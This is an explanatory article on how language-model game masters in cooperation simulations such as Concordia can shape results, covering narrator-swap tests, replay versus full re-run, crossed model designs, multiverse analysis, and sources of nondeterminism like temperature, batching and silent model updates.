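# Narrator-swap tests and the reliability of language-model game masters in cooperation simulations

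## What a language-model game master does in a cooperation simulation

A cooperation simulation is a computer experiment in which several artificial agents could all gain by working together, but each has some reason not to. In newer simulations, the agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These agents act by writing sentences, such as an offer, a threat or a promise to join a strike. Researchers then judge from the resulting story how cooperative each agent was.

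When an agent in a cooperation simulation writes that it offers a neighbour half the harvest, something has to decide whether the neighbour heard, whether there was a harvest to give, and what happened next. In many of these simulations, another language model does this. It is called the game master, after the person who narrates the world and rules on players' actions in tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. Some researchers call it the "narrator" or "referee" instead. Any finding about cooperation from such a simulation may therefore depend on which model was the game master.

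Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, is a good place to see what the role involves because its developers have published the order of operations in detail. A public contest in 2024 used Concordia to rank agents from 25 teams.

### One turn in Concordia

In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) divide a simulation between player agents and a game master, which exchange text in plain English. Player agents receive observations and write actions. The game master receives those actions and writes event statements, short sentences that establish what has happened. It also tracks variables such as money or votes, which ordinary program code can store and check. Vezhnevets and colleagues call these variables "grounded".

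In this invented turn, modelled on one of the contest's scenarios, two villages expect raiders and have no common defence yet. Mara, an elder of the upper village, has 30 coins.

1. The game master brings its picture of the world up to date and sends Mara the part she can see: raiders burned a farm last night, and Tomas, elder of the lower village, is standing at the well.
2. It asks Mara's agent for an action. The agent writes an attempted action: Mara proposes to Tomas that each village pay ten coins into a joint defence fund, and offers to pay first.
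3. The game master gathers what it holds on the state of the world, reasons in writing through several steps, and produces an event statement. Say it comes out as "Tomas welcomed the idea, and Mara put ten coins in the chest." It could equally have come out as "Tomas said he would think about it, and they parted."
4. The event statement goes into the game master's memory, and the tracked variables change to match: Mara now has 20 coins and the fund has 10.
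5. Other players receive observations of the event, but only those who, in the game master's judgement, noticed it.
6. The game master checks whether the episode is over. In set-ups that score the players, a score follows from the outcomes.

Step 3 matters most, and it can contain more than readers might expect. In one example from the Concordia documentation, the action "Bob calls Alice" leads to an event in which Alice didn't respond, although nobody playing Alice chose that.

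Vezhnevets and colleagues write the step as $e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(z_t), a_t)$. The language model reads the attempted action $a_t$ and a write-up $f^e(z_t)$ of the current state of the world, then assigns probabilities $p$ to possible texts. The event $e_t$ is a random draw from those probabilities, so the same action in the same situation can lead to different events. Each event also enters the memory from which the game master writes up the next state, so Tomas's shrug on the first day is still a fact about the world on the second.

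Designers can handle some of this with code instead of the model. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes Concordia's later design, in which a game master combines program code with model calls. The game master can invent freely, follow hard-coded rules, or do something in between.

### Ruling, informing and scoring

The turn above contains three different jobs, and each can push measured cooperation up or down.

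Ruling means deciding what an attempted action causes. If the game master tends to turn a friendly proposal into a finished deal, Mara's village has a defence fund by noon, but if it tends to treat proposals as talk, the same words leave the fund at zero. A ruling that blocks a hostile action can also make a run look more cooperative than the player was. If another villager tries to steal from the chest and the game master rules that the lock holds, the fund survives. Ruling also covers clashes, such as two players reaching for the same coins, and impossible moves, such as Mara trying to pay 40 coins when she has 30.

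In informing, the game master chooses who learns what. Much cooperation is conditional, meaning that people give if they see others giving. If the event statement leaves out that Mara paid first, or if Tomas receives no observation of it, he won't know there is a payment to match, even if he would have matched it. Withholding information can also help cooperation, since a theft that nobody hears about does not break anyone's trust.

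*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) traces an example of this job going wrong. The study ran 200 short Concordia simulations in which one character says something that the other could take literally or not, such as "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken and perhaps only one of them knows. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote both the characters' choices and the game master's text. In one case, the record of the scene included a character's belief that the other had noticed his sister. The game master left out this belief when it condensed the scene into an event statement, a step that every player's knowledge of the world has to pass through. The effects it then wrote for the characters no longer fitted the situation. The same model rated such effects for coherence with the original scene from 1 to 5, with two human annotators checking the ratings, and the highest average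 was 2.11. Lombardi and Lenci were testing whether the model could reason about beliefs, not whether agents cooperate, and they warn that having a model grade its own output is circular. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model, and a stronger one may lose less.

Scoring turns the outcome into a number. Sometimes this is arithmetic, such as counting coins, but a model can also read the story and judge how well each player did. A scoring model might credit Mara with an alliance because Tomas "welcomed the idea", or only once he hands over his ten coins. Even purely arithmetic scoring depends on the game master's earlier rulings, which determine how many coins there are to count.

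### Model, prompt, temperature and seed

Four settings determine which ruling comes out, and a researcher who wants to know whether the referee matters can change any of them.

The *model* is the particular trained network, for instance GPT-4o-mini or Google's Gemma 2. Models trained on different text, or trained differently afterwards, assign different probabilities to "Tomas welcomed the idea". In the README for Google DeepMind's *Concordia*, the developers tell users that the quality of results depends on the model used, and that some models are better at role-playing than others.

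The *prompt* is everything the model reads before it writes: the designer's standing instructions, the description of the world and the player's attempted action. A designer can keep the model and change only the instructions, say from "decide what would realistically happen" to "decide what happens next". Even a small edit like this can change the output, because language models are often sensitive to exact wording. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommended in 2023 that researchers deliberately vary such details to check that those which should be irrelevant don't affect the results. They added that these checks cannot replace a test against real people's behaviour.

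*Temperature* controls how adventurous the random draw is. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each it assigns a probability to every candidate. Temperature $T$ reshapes those probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If the next word is "welcomed" with probability 0.6 and "refused" with probability 0.4 at $T = 1$, the split is about 0.69 to 0.31 at $T = 0.5$ and about 0.55 to 0.45 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of "welcomed" approaches 1, so a moderate preference becomes the same choice every time. A low temperature makes a game master more repeatable, but not necessarily fairer or more accurate.

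The *seed* is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and so determines which of the possible words the model produces. Changing only the seed gives another random draw from the same probabilities. In Concordia, chance also sets the order in which players act in each step, so Tomas might speak before Mara.

### The Concordia Contest

The contest shows what rests on these choices in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, ran it with Google DeepMind and several universities as part of NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In its announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, the organisers defined an agent's cooperative intelligence as its ability to reach its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across different settings and partners. Smith,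 Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, reported the results. There were five types of scenario:

- **Reality Show.** Contestants talk, then commit to a choice, in a run of small games with known payoffs. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.
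- **Pub Coordination.** Friends try to end up in the same pub although they have different favourites, and a pub may turn out to be closed.
- **Haggling.** Two to four merchants bargain over prices across several rounds.
- **Labor Collective Action.** Workers strike or keep earning. A strike raises wages for everybody, but only if enough of them join.
- **State Formation.** Two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance, and the elders have to bring their own villagers along. Mara and Tomas come from here.

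The designers built the scenarios so that an agent would do well for itself only by finding gains it could share with others. This let them use each agent's own returns as a measure of cooperation. In some runs, copies of an entry formed the majority, with a few strangers among them, and in others a single copy joined a group of strangers. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final test used 14 they had not seen.

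All agents ran on the same model, so no team could win by paying for a better one. The model was Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small and cheap enough for the contest's budget. Entrants supplied only the code around it, which handled memory, calculations and the questions the agent put to the model before acting. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

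The average score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005, on a scale from 0 for the worst score theoretically possible in a scenario to 1 for the best. Results varied a lot by scenario, and in one the agents averaged close to 0.9. Smith and colleagues also compared each entry with a preset "rational agent" baseline, using a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios. Only five entries scored clearly higher than the baseline. The organisers' earlier summary, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, reports that 15 submissions beat the best baseline. The two counts are probably compatible, since exactly 15 entries stand above the rational agent in the contest's main ranking, and for ten of them the lead was presumably too small to distinguish from chance.

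In the appendix, Smith and colleagues write that the game master decided what events resulted from the agents' intended actions, and that each environment had a scoring model, also a language model, which scored the agents on those events. They do not explicitly say which model was the game master. However, they call Gemma 2 9B the contest's official model, list calls to it as the only computing requirement for a rerun, and name no other model for the game master. Gemma 2 9B therefore most likely played the agents, acted as game master and did the scoring. Smith and colleagues report results with only one model because they lacked computing power.

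Holding the model fixed was a sensible way to compare the teams' code, because it removed one explanation for why agent A beat agent B. But it doesn't show whether A would also beat B under a different game master. The standard error of 0.005 doesn't cover that either, because it measures the scatter among scores from the same set-up. One sign that the choice of model may have mattered is that entrants complained, in a survey after the contest, that the organisers had changed the evaluation model midway and upset their baselines. That was an accidental swap of some kind, but Smith and colleagues give no figures for it and don't say which roles the change affected.

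### Why small gaps make the referee matter

A game master can change the ranking of agents if it favors some styles of play over others. A stricter game master that lowered every score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose one agent makes warm, vague offers and another makes blunt, exact ones. A game master that readily treats goodwill as agreement helps the first, and one that requires a price and a date helps the second, though neither is necessarily making a mistake. Persuasion is an obvious place for this to happen, because an event statement can describe a speech as moving or as falling flat, and because, of the abilities Smith and colleagues estimated, persuasion most distinguished the top agents from the baseline.

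A fairly small difference of that sort could change the contest's main ranking, which used Elo ratings. In this system, also used in chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. First place had 1588 points and seventh had 1553. On the usual formula, a 35-point gap means that the leader wins about 55 of 100 head-to-head comparisons, so the two would change places if a new game master turned six of those wins into losses. The gap between first and second was only 11 points, which makes their comparisons nearly even. First place's lead over the rational agent was more secure, at 111 points, or roughly 65 wins in 100.

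The ranking did change when the entries got new partners. For the last round, the organisers put five leading entries and the rational agent into games with one another. In2AI Megamind, which had been first, got the lowest Elo rating of the six, below even the rational agent, although three other ways of ranking the same games put it fourth. The winner had previously been fourth. Because new partners caused these changes, they are not evidence about game masters, but they do show that the earlier leads did not hold under every change of conditions.

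Professional wargamers have argued about a similar problem with human referees. In a military wargame, teams play the opposing sides and an adjudicator, which can be a person, a panel, a model or a fixed rule, decides what their moves achieve. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the common methods produce unreliable results on new problems, where there is little experience or data to draw on. He blames this partly on the "incorrect assumption that adjudicators are impartial controllers instead of dominant players" and partly on treating the players' choices as the game's main output, as a cooperation simulation does.

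He was writing about human adjudicators in unfamiliar strategic situations, such as a regional nuclear conflict, so his claim applies only partly here. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs can follow mechanically from the players' choices, and an adjudicator who applies the table is hardly a player. The claim fits State Formation much better, because there the adjudicator has to judge whether a speech at a well amounts to an alliance.

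## What it means for a result to depend on the game master

If one game master rules that Mara's speech at the well has sealed the alliance, and a second, given the same speech, rules that it hasn't, that ruling depends on the game master. The study's result may still be independent of the game master, because researchers usually publish how often agents cooperated, that one agent cooperated more than another, or an explanation of why, rather than single rulings.

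### Three levels of dependence

A result can depend on the game master at three levels. The lowest is the single ruling, where a *flip* is an action whose outcome differs between two rulings when everything else, including any dice, is the same. The second is the cooperation rate, such as the percentage of episodes in which an agent kept to a shared deal. The highest is the finding that a researcher draws from the rates. This can be a contrast (agent A cooperates more than agent B under the same game master), a ranking of many agents, or a claimed mechanism, such as "villagers pay in because they see others pay".

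Many individual rulings can change while the overall rate barely moves. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) took 378 player actions recorded in nine games of an exercise about a real AI security incident. A fixed rulebook had originally decided whether each action succeeded, based partly on the roll of a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the die rolls and had a panel of four language models rule on the same actions. The panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Some of those changes are probably noise, since a model can also disagree with its own earlier rulings. Epstein measured success, not cooperation, but changes in opposite directions would cancel in an average cooperation rate too.

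A single changed ruling can also overturn a finding. Suppose a strike succeeds if at least six of ten workers join, and the first game master counts exactly six. If a new game master decides that one worker's "I'm with you in spirit" doesn't count as joining, the strike fails, wages stay the same, and the agent who seemed to be a good organiser now seems to be a bad one.

An explanation of why agents cooperate can be wrong even when the cooperation rates hold up. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added behavioural rules to simulated agents' instructions and measured how group outcomes changed. In their simulation of cooperative cascades, where generosity spreads because people copy generous partners, some contribution effects appeared in the first period, before any agent had seen what a partner did, so copying cannot have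 caused them. A game master could create the same false impression of copying by describing every neighbour as friendly from the start. Contributions would rise and agent A might still beat agent B, but copying would be the wrong explanation. To catch this, a researcher has to read the trajectories (the full sequence of actions, rulings and observations in each run) as well as the totals.

A claim about which agent is best probably needs testing with fewer game masters than a claim that a small effect exists. Liu and colleagues tested five rules in a public-goods game, where each player can pay into a pot that benefits everybody. They used 268 configurations, each combining a language model with particular wordings of the instructions, and then drew random subsets to see how many configurations were needed for stable conclusions. Every subset of eight or more gave the same leading rule. At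 40 configurations, however, conclusions about each rule's own effect agreed with the full sample only 80.4% of the time, mainly because rules with effects near zero stayed uncertain. The configurations varied the players' side of the simulation and not the game master, so applying this result to game masters is an inference.

### Main effect and interaction

The levels are easier to keep apart with the measured outcome written as a function:

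$$Y = f(a, c, m, p, T, s)$$

Here $Y$ is the cooperation measured in one run, $a$ is the player agent and $c$ is the condition, such as the scenario or the choice of partners. The next three inputs belong to the game master: its model $m$, its prompt $p$ and its temperature $T$. Together they make up one game master, $g = (m, p, T)$. The seed $s$ is luck, and a researcher removes most of it by averaging over many runs:

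$$\mu(a, c, g) = \mathbb{E}_s\,[\,f(a, c, m, p, T, s)\,]$$

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for simulations in general. It defines the effect of a change as the average difference in outcome, over random draws, between two set-ups that differ in exactly one component. Someone who swaps the game master's model and also rewrites its prompt, because the new model needs different formatting, has changed two components, so the comparison no longer fits the definition.

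Now fix the condition, so that $c$ drops out of the notation, and let several agents play under several game masters. (To study one agent under two conditions instead, put the conditions where the agents stand.) The *main effect* $M$ of a game master is how far it moves the average of all agents up or down. The *interaction* $I$ is what remains for a particular agent after allowing for that agent's own average and for the game master's main effect:

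$$M(g) = \bar\mu(g) - \bar\mu \qquad\qquad I(a, g) = \mu(a, g) - \bar\mu(a) - \bar\mu(g) + \bar\mu$$

The bars are averages: $\bar\mu(g)$ over agents, $\bar\mu(a)$ over game masters, and $\bar\mu$ over both. Subtracting agent B's rate from agent A's under the same game master gives the contrast $D(g)$, and the main effect cancels:

$$D(g) = \mu(A, g) - \mu(B, g) = \bar D + I(A, g) - I(B, g)$$

where $\bar D$ is the average contrast over all the game masters. Uniform strictness or leniency therefore drops out, and only the interaction can change the comparison.

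The following numbers are invented. They give the cooperation rates of two agents, in per cent, under five game masters.

| Game master | Agent A | Agent B | Average of A and B | Contrast (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | +15 |
| 2 | 80 | 66 | 73.0 | +14 |
| 3 | 48 | 52 | 50.0 | −4 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 65.0 | +10 |
| 5 | 55 | 46 | 50.5 | +9 |
| Average | 62.6 | 53.8 | 58.2 | +8.8 |

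Agent A's cooperation rate ranges from 48% to 80% across game masters, a spread of 32 points. The claim "Agent A cooperates 80% of the time" therefore mostly reflects game master 2, under which the average rate is 73.0%, 14.8 points above the overall average of 58.2%. Agent A's lead over the other agent is almost the same under game masters 1 and 2, at 15 and 14 points, even though both agents score about 20 points lower under game master 1.

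Game master 3, by contrast, reverses the agents' order. Its main effect lowers both agents by 8.2 points, and its interaction lowers A by another 6.4 and raises B by 6.4. A falls from 62.6 to 48, and B falls from 53.8 to 52.

The game masters' main effects account for 73% of the total squared variation among the ten rates, the difference between the agents for 17%, and the interaction between agent and game master for 10%. Although the game masters' main effects are the largest source of variation, they cannot change which agent comes out ahead, because they shift every agent's rate by the same amount. The only reversal comes from the interaction.

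In a real study, each cell would also have sampling error. With 50 episodes per cell, each scored as cooperative or not, the contrast in any row has a standard error of about 10 points. The 13-point difference between the contrasts of game masters 3 and 5 has a standard error of about 14 points, so a reversal of that size could easily be due to chance. It is harder to decide whether one reversal in five is enough to reject the claim that A is more cooperative, and the answer depends partly on whether game master 3 belonged in the table.

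A game master's model and its instructions can also interact. Epstein told two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to start from a difficulty set by the rulebook and adjust it where a player's argument warranted. Gemini kept the rulebook's number in 92.9% of rulings and Opus in 16.4%. In a second version of the instructions, the models set the difficulty from scratch. Across both models and both versions, the choice of instructions explained 0.2% of the variance in how likely an action was to succeed, the choice of model 1.0%, and the interaction between them 5.6%. All three are small beside the differences between the actions themselves (34%) and the variation that no factor explained (59%). But the interaction is still a reason to treat model, prompt and temperature as one package, because a prompt's effect on one game master is a poor guide to its effect on another.

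### Replay and full re-run

A *narrator swap* repeats a test and changes only the game master. It can be done in two ways. In a *replay*, the new game master rules on actions the players have already taken, and the players cannot react. In a *full re-run*, the simulation starts over under the new game master.

Epstein used replay. In one example, a player claims a 60% chance of success and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets the difficulty at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with a 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to choose its own numbers, sets the difficulty at 12 and adds nothing, so the action fails. The action and the roll are the same, so the different outcome must come from the adjudicator, through either a stable difference in judgement or run-to-run noise.

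Replay is precise, but it tests only part of a game master's job. It can test ruling, and it can test scoring if the researcher scores the new events. It cannot test informing, because the players' recorded actions stay the same whatever the new game master tells them. If the new game master never tells Tomas that Mara paid first, Tomas still pays in the replay.

Recorded actions can also stop making sense. In the original run, Mara's ten coins went into the chest on the first day, and on the second she asked Tomas to match them. If the new game master rules that the two parted without a deal on the first day, her request refers to a payment that never happened. The researcher can keep the original history and ask for one new ruling at a time, which makes each comparison clean but has the new game master respond to events it might never have produced. Or the researcher can let the new rulings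 accumulate, and the players' actions will gradually stop fitting them. In Epstein's replay, each model saw its own earlier rulings from that game while the actions stayed as recorded. This did little harm because the players followed a fixed script and had not been reacting to rulings. It would do more harm with live agents that plan around what has happened.

A full re-run avoids these problems because the players respond to the world they are actually in. Epstein rejected it for the study because nobody can trace a changed outcome in turn five to the adjudicator, since the outcome may come from everything the adjudicator set in motion three turns earlier. That objection holds for any single outcome, but not for averages. If only the game master changes, and there are enough runs to average out luck, the difference in average cooperation is an effect of the swap, including any effect that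 comes through the players' responses. In causal inference terms, replay estimates a direct effect (how the game master changes rulings on given actions), and a full re-run estimates the total effect (which includes how the players respond). Most claims about cooperation are about the total effect. However, a full re-run can't show which ruling caused the difference, and it needs many more runs because two runs under the same game master already diverge by chance.

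A change can affect a player very differently against fixed opponents than in live play, and either effect can be larger. Ye and colleagues gave players in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma the same strategic personality either as a paragraph of prose or as a bullet list, with 30 runs per condition. When GPT-5.2 played against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, the change of format shifted its cooperation by 27 points on average. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the same change shifted cooperation by 75 points, from 98.2% to 23.0%. Live interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 46 and 29 points, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek v3.2.

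This experiment changed the players' prompts, and its payoffs came from a table, not a game master. It is evidence that feedback between players can magnify or dampen a small disturbance, and a flipped ruling is such a disturbance. So a re-run could change the level of cooperation even if a replay shows few flips, and a replay with many flips may overstate the harm. It makes sense to replay first, because that takes little compute and shows where game masters disagree, and then to re-run the conditions the finding depends on.

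### Crossing player models with game-master models

Many simulations use a single model for both the players and the game master. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), a study built on Concordia, used Gemma 2 for every language-model operation, including the game master's, and the Concordia Contest most likely did too. If another team repeats such a study with a different model and cooperation falls, the players and the game master have both changed, so nobody can tell which change caused the drop.

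A *crossed design* separates the two by pairing each player model with each game-master model. Here is the smallest version, again with invented cooperation rates in per cent and two models, P and Q:

| | Game master P | Game master Q |
|---|---|---|
| Players P | 70 | 58 |
| Players Q | 55 | 52 |

When a team replaces P with Q as both players and game master, cooperation drops 18 points, from 70 to 52. Changing only the game master from P to Q lowers cooperation by 12 points when the players are P, but by only 3 when they are Q. How much of the 18-point drop is due to the game master therefore depends on which model is playing.

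In this table, cooperation is also higher when players and game master share a model (61 on average) than when they don't (56.5). One possible cause is that the game master rules more favourably on text that resembles its own. Epstein's review of earlier work cites evidence that language models acting as judges favour their own writing. A study that runs only matched pairs could not detect any such bias, because it would be present in every cell.

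Crossing three player models with three game-master models, under two conditions and with 30 runs per cell, takes 540 runs, so it costs more than testing only matched pairs, which takes 180. Holding the player model fixed and varying only the game master also takes 180 runs. This tests whether the result depends on the game master, but only for that one player model.

A researcher can test different combinations of game master and agent models only if the software and the write-up keep the two roles separate. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes a standard way to specify simulations that makes the layer between agents and environment a separate object, inspired by Concordia's game master. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, requires a separate record for each role that a model plays and each point where the program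 calls a model. With records like these, a reader can at least see when "we used Gemma 2" means that the model did two or three different jobs.

Swapping the game master can change other things besides the players. Epstein ran some Opus 5 rulings inside an agent session, which adds its own instructions and tools, while every Gemini ruling came from a bare call to the model, so comparing the two mixes a change of model with a change in how the program calls it. Epstein added a set of bare Opus rulings to separate the two effects.

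### Which game masters count

Agent A wins under four of the five game masters in the table, by 9 to 15 points, but the result reverses under game master 3. Anyone who likes the finding and has seen the numbers will find some reason why game master 3 was a bad referee, while a sceptic could keep adding game masters until another reversal turned up, and both could be sincere.

Statisticians have dealt with a similar problem. Before analysing data, a researcher makes many small choices, such as which outliers to drop, and several options are often equally reasonable. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed running the analysis under every reasonable combination of these choices and reporting all the results. They applied this *multiverse analysis* to a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity and political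 attitudes. In the first of the two studies behind the claim, the religiosity effect was statistically significant in only 7 of 120 reasonable versions of the data.

*Specification curve analysis* develops the same idea. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) set out its three steps in *Specification Curve*, a working paper published in final form in 2020. The researcher lists all the reasonable specifications (ways of running the analysis), plots the estimates in order of size with the choices behind each one marked underneath, and tests whether the whole curve could have arisen by chance. Their example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates pointed in the claimed direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. For the test, they proposed shuffling the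 hurricanes' names at random, which breaks any real link to deaths, and recomputing all 1,728 estimates for each shuffle.

A researcher can treat each game master as one specification. The curve for the invented table would run −4, +9, +10, +14, +15, with each game master's model, prompt and temperature marked below, so a reader could see whether the low values share a prompt. For the joint test, the researcher would shuffle the labels "A" and "B" among episodes and recompute the whole curve. The analogy fits replays better than full re-runs, because a multiverse analysis reworks one fixed set of data, much as a replay reworks one set of recorded actions. Each full re-run generates new data, so part of the spread along its curve comes from new random variation.

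The method depends on a list of game masters that the researcher is willing to defend, called the *admissible set*. Simonsohn and colleagues count a specification as reasonable if it fits the theory, is likely to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another one. By analogy, an admissible game master must referee the situation that the study is about, do so competently, and differ from the others in some way that could matter. The same model at temperatures 0.70 and 0.71 therefore counts as one game master.

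Individually sound choices can still make an unsound combination. Three models, three prompts and two temperatures give 18 possible game masters, but a small model may fail to follow a long, many-step prompt that a larger one handles well. For this reason, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) advise checking whole combinations and recording why any were left out in *Multicurious*, their guide to multiverse analysis.

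They also separate options that are *defensible* from options that are *equivalent*. An option is defensible if a study using it alone would pass peer review, and two options are equivalent if they address the same question well enough to be interchangeable. A prompt that asks for "what would realistically happen" and one that asks for "what makes the best story" might each be defensible in some study, but the second describes a different world, where alliances might collapse because that makes a better story. Pooling the two would treat a difference of subject as measurement error. Short and colleagues adopt an earlier scheme that sorts alternatives into equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain. Researchers keep the equivalent alternatives, drop the less justifiable of the non-equivalent ones, and use their own judgement on the uncertain ones.

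*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the team behind the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, makes a related distinction. A change is context-relevant if it alters the social situation under study, and context-irrelevant if it alters only the implementation. Telling the game master that the villagers distrust strangers is context-relevant, so if cooperation then falls, the researcher has learned something about where the finding applies. Rewording the instruction "decide what happens next" is context-irrelevant, so if cooperation falls after that change, the result counts against the finding.

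Researchers need to settle these matters before they see any results, because every criterion above leaves room for judgement. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole curve, which means filing the plan publicly in advance. Short and colleagues would also have researchers file their reasons for each inclusion and exclusion. Preregistering a single game master stops a researcher from choosing one because it gives favourable results, but it doesn't show what results the others would have produced.

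Choosing competent game masters takes some data, which a researcher could collect by adapting a procedure from Liu and colleagues. Before testing any behavioural rule, they adjust the simulation and screen candidate models on baseline runs only, so the choice cannot favour a particular rule. A researcher could have each candidate game master referee some trial episodes with neither A nor B in them, then check whether the coins add up, whether it invents decisions for the players, and whether it lets the same deal both succeed and fail. The researcher would keep every game master that passes, regardless of how it later affects the contrast.

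A list that admits too many game masters distorts the answer as badly as one that admits too few. A game master that loses track of who agreed to what will rule almost at random, and under random rulings any two agents look much the same. If the list includes enough of these game masters, a real difference between agents A and B will appear fragile. Stronger models often come out after registration, and the researcher can run these too and report them separately as late additions.

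## How much the same game master disagrees with itself

When a researcher swaps the game master and some outcomes change, some of them might also have changed if the researcher had rerun the old game master. Epstein's *noise floor* is the share of outcomes that flip when the same game master is rerun with the same actions and the same dice. A swap is informative only if it changes more outcomes than a rerun would.

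### Temperature and the three seeds

The most obvious source of noise is sampling. Suppose a ruling on Mara's offer comes down to one word, and at temperature 1 the game master gives "welcomed" a probability of 0.6 and "refused" 0.4. Two independent rulings then disagree 48% of the time, and halving the temperature only lowers this to 43%. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the same change cuts disagreement from 9.5% to about 0.6%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes easy rulings consistent before close ones, and the close ones are probably also where different game masters disagree.

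A simulation usually has three sources of chance: the game master's choice of words, the players' choice of words, and whatever the program itself randomises, such as dice or the order of play. Many programs set all three from a single seed, so changing that seed reveals little about the game master. For example, a game master that always gives an action a 60% chance of success has a noise floor of zero. If the researcher also rerolls the dice, 48% of outcomes will differ between two runs on average, entirely because of the dice.

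The remedy is to give each source of randomness its own generator and vary one source at a time. Separate generators also keep the length of the game master's text from affecting other draws. If the game master and the players draw from one shared stream, a game master that writes a longer event statement uses up more random numbers, which shifts every later draw in the run, including the dice.

Even so, the separation is clean only in a replay. In a full re-run, fixing the players' seed does not keep their responses the same, because once the game master writes a different sentence, the players read different text and the same random numbers pick out different words.

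### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

A model often produces different text from the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces the cause to rounding and server traffic.

Computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When traffic changes the batch size, the probabilities shift very slightly. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, this shift is enough to swap their ranking.

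Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to one large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". A researcher who rents a model over the internet can't prevent this variation because they can't control the other customers' traffic.

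Running the model on your own hardware helps only partly. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared. In one case where two answers diverged, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one set-up, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other.

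The two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, varied more than the other two on most of the tests. That is a bad sign for game masters like Concordia's, which reason in writing through several steps before producing an event statement, because two runs can diverge at any step.

When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though in a separate speed test the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that such software can still give different results on different types of chip, and proposes a version that doesn't. Someone running an open model can therefore get exactly repeatable output now, but more slowly.

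Long simulations magnify small differences. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested agents on 500 real software bugs, using three models, each with two sets of tools. Each combination attempted every bug ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the model's recommended temperature, for 60,000 runs in total. For one model, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at zero. Temperature zero delayed the split but didn't prevent it, and overall scores were no steadier. In one pair of runs, the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other at token 94, and only the second run fixed the bug.

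Setting the temperature to zero also changed how well some agents worked. The model in the token example solved 31.4% of the bugs at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A researcher who sets a game master's temperature to zero to remove noise may therefore get a different game master, and should treat the change as a narrator swap.

### Silent updates

Companies that host models sometimes change them, or the software that serves them, while keeping the same name. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that hosted models drift this way, "sometimes silently". They ran all their tests within five weeks and did not measure the size of the drift. Nobody seems to have measured it for game masters either.

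Epstein ran the repeats six weeks after the original rulings, so the measured noise floors include the effects of anything that changed in between. Epstein thinks a change was most likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google was serving as a preview. A researcher can limit this problem by alternating the original rulings, the repeats and the swap over the same few days. Having the game master rule on the same small set of actions every day would also show when the model served under that name had changed.

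Caching can make a game master look more consistent than it is. Some services and libraries store a response and return the copy when the same request arrives again. A repeat run would then show perfect agreement, even if the game master's new responses would have differed. Norman and colleagues turned caching off.

### What a swap has to beat

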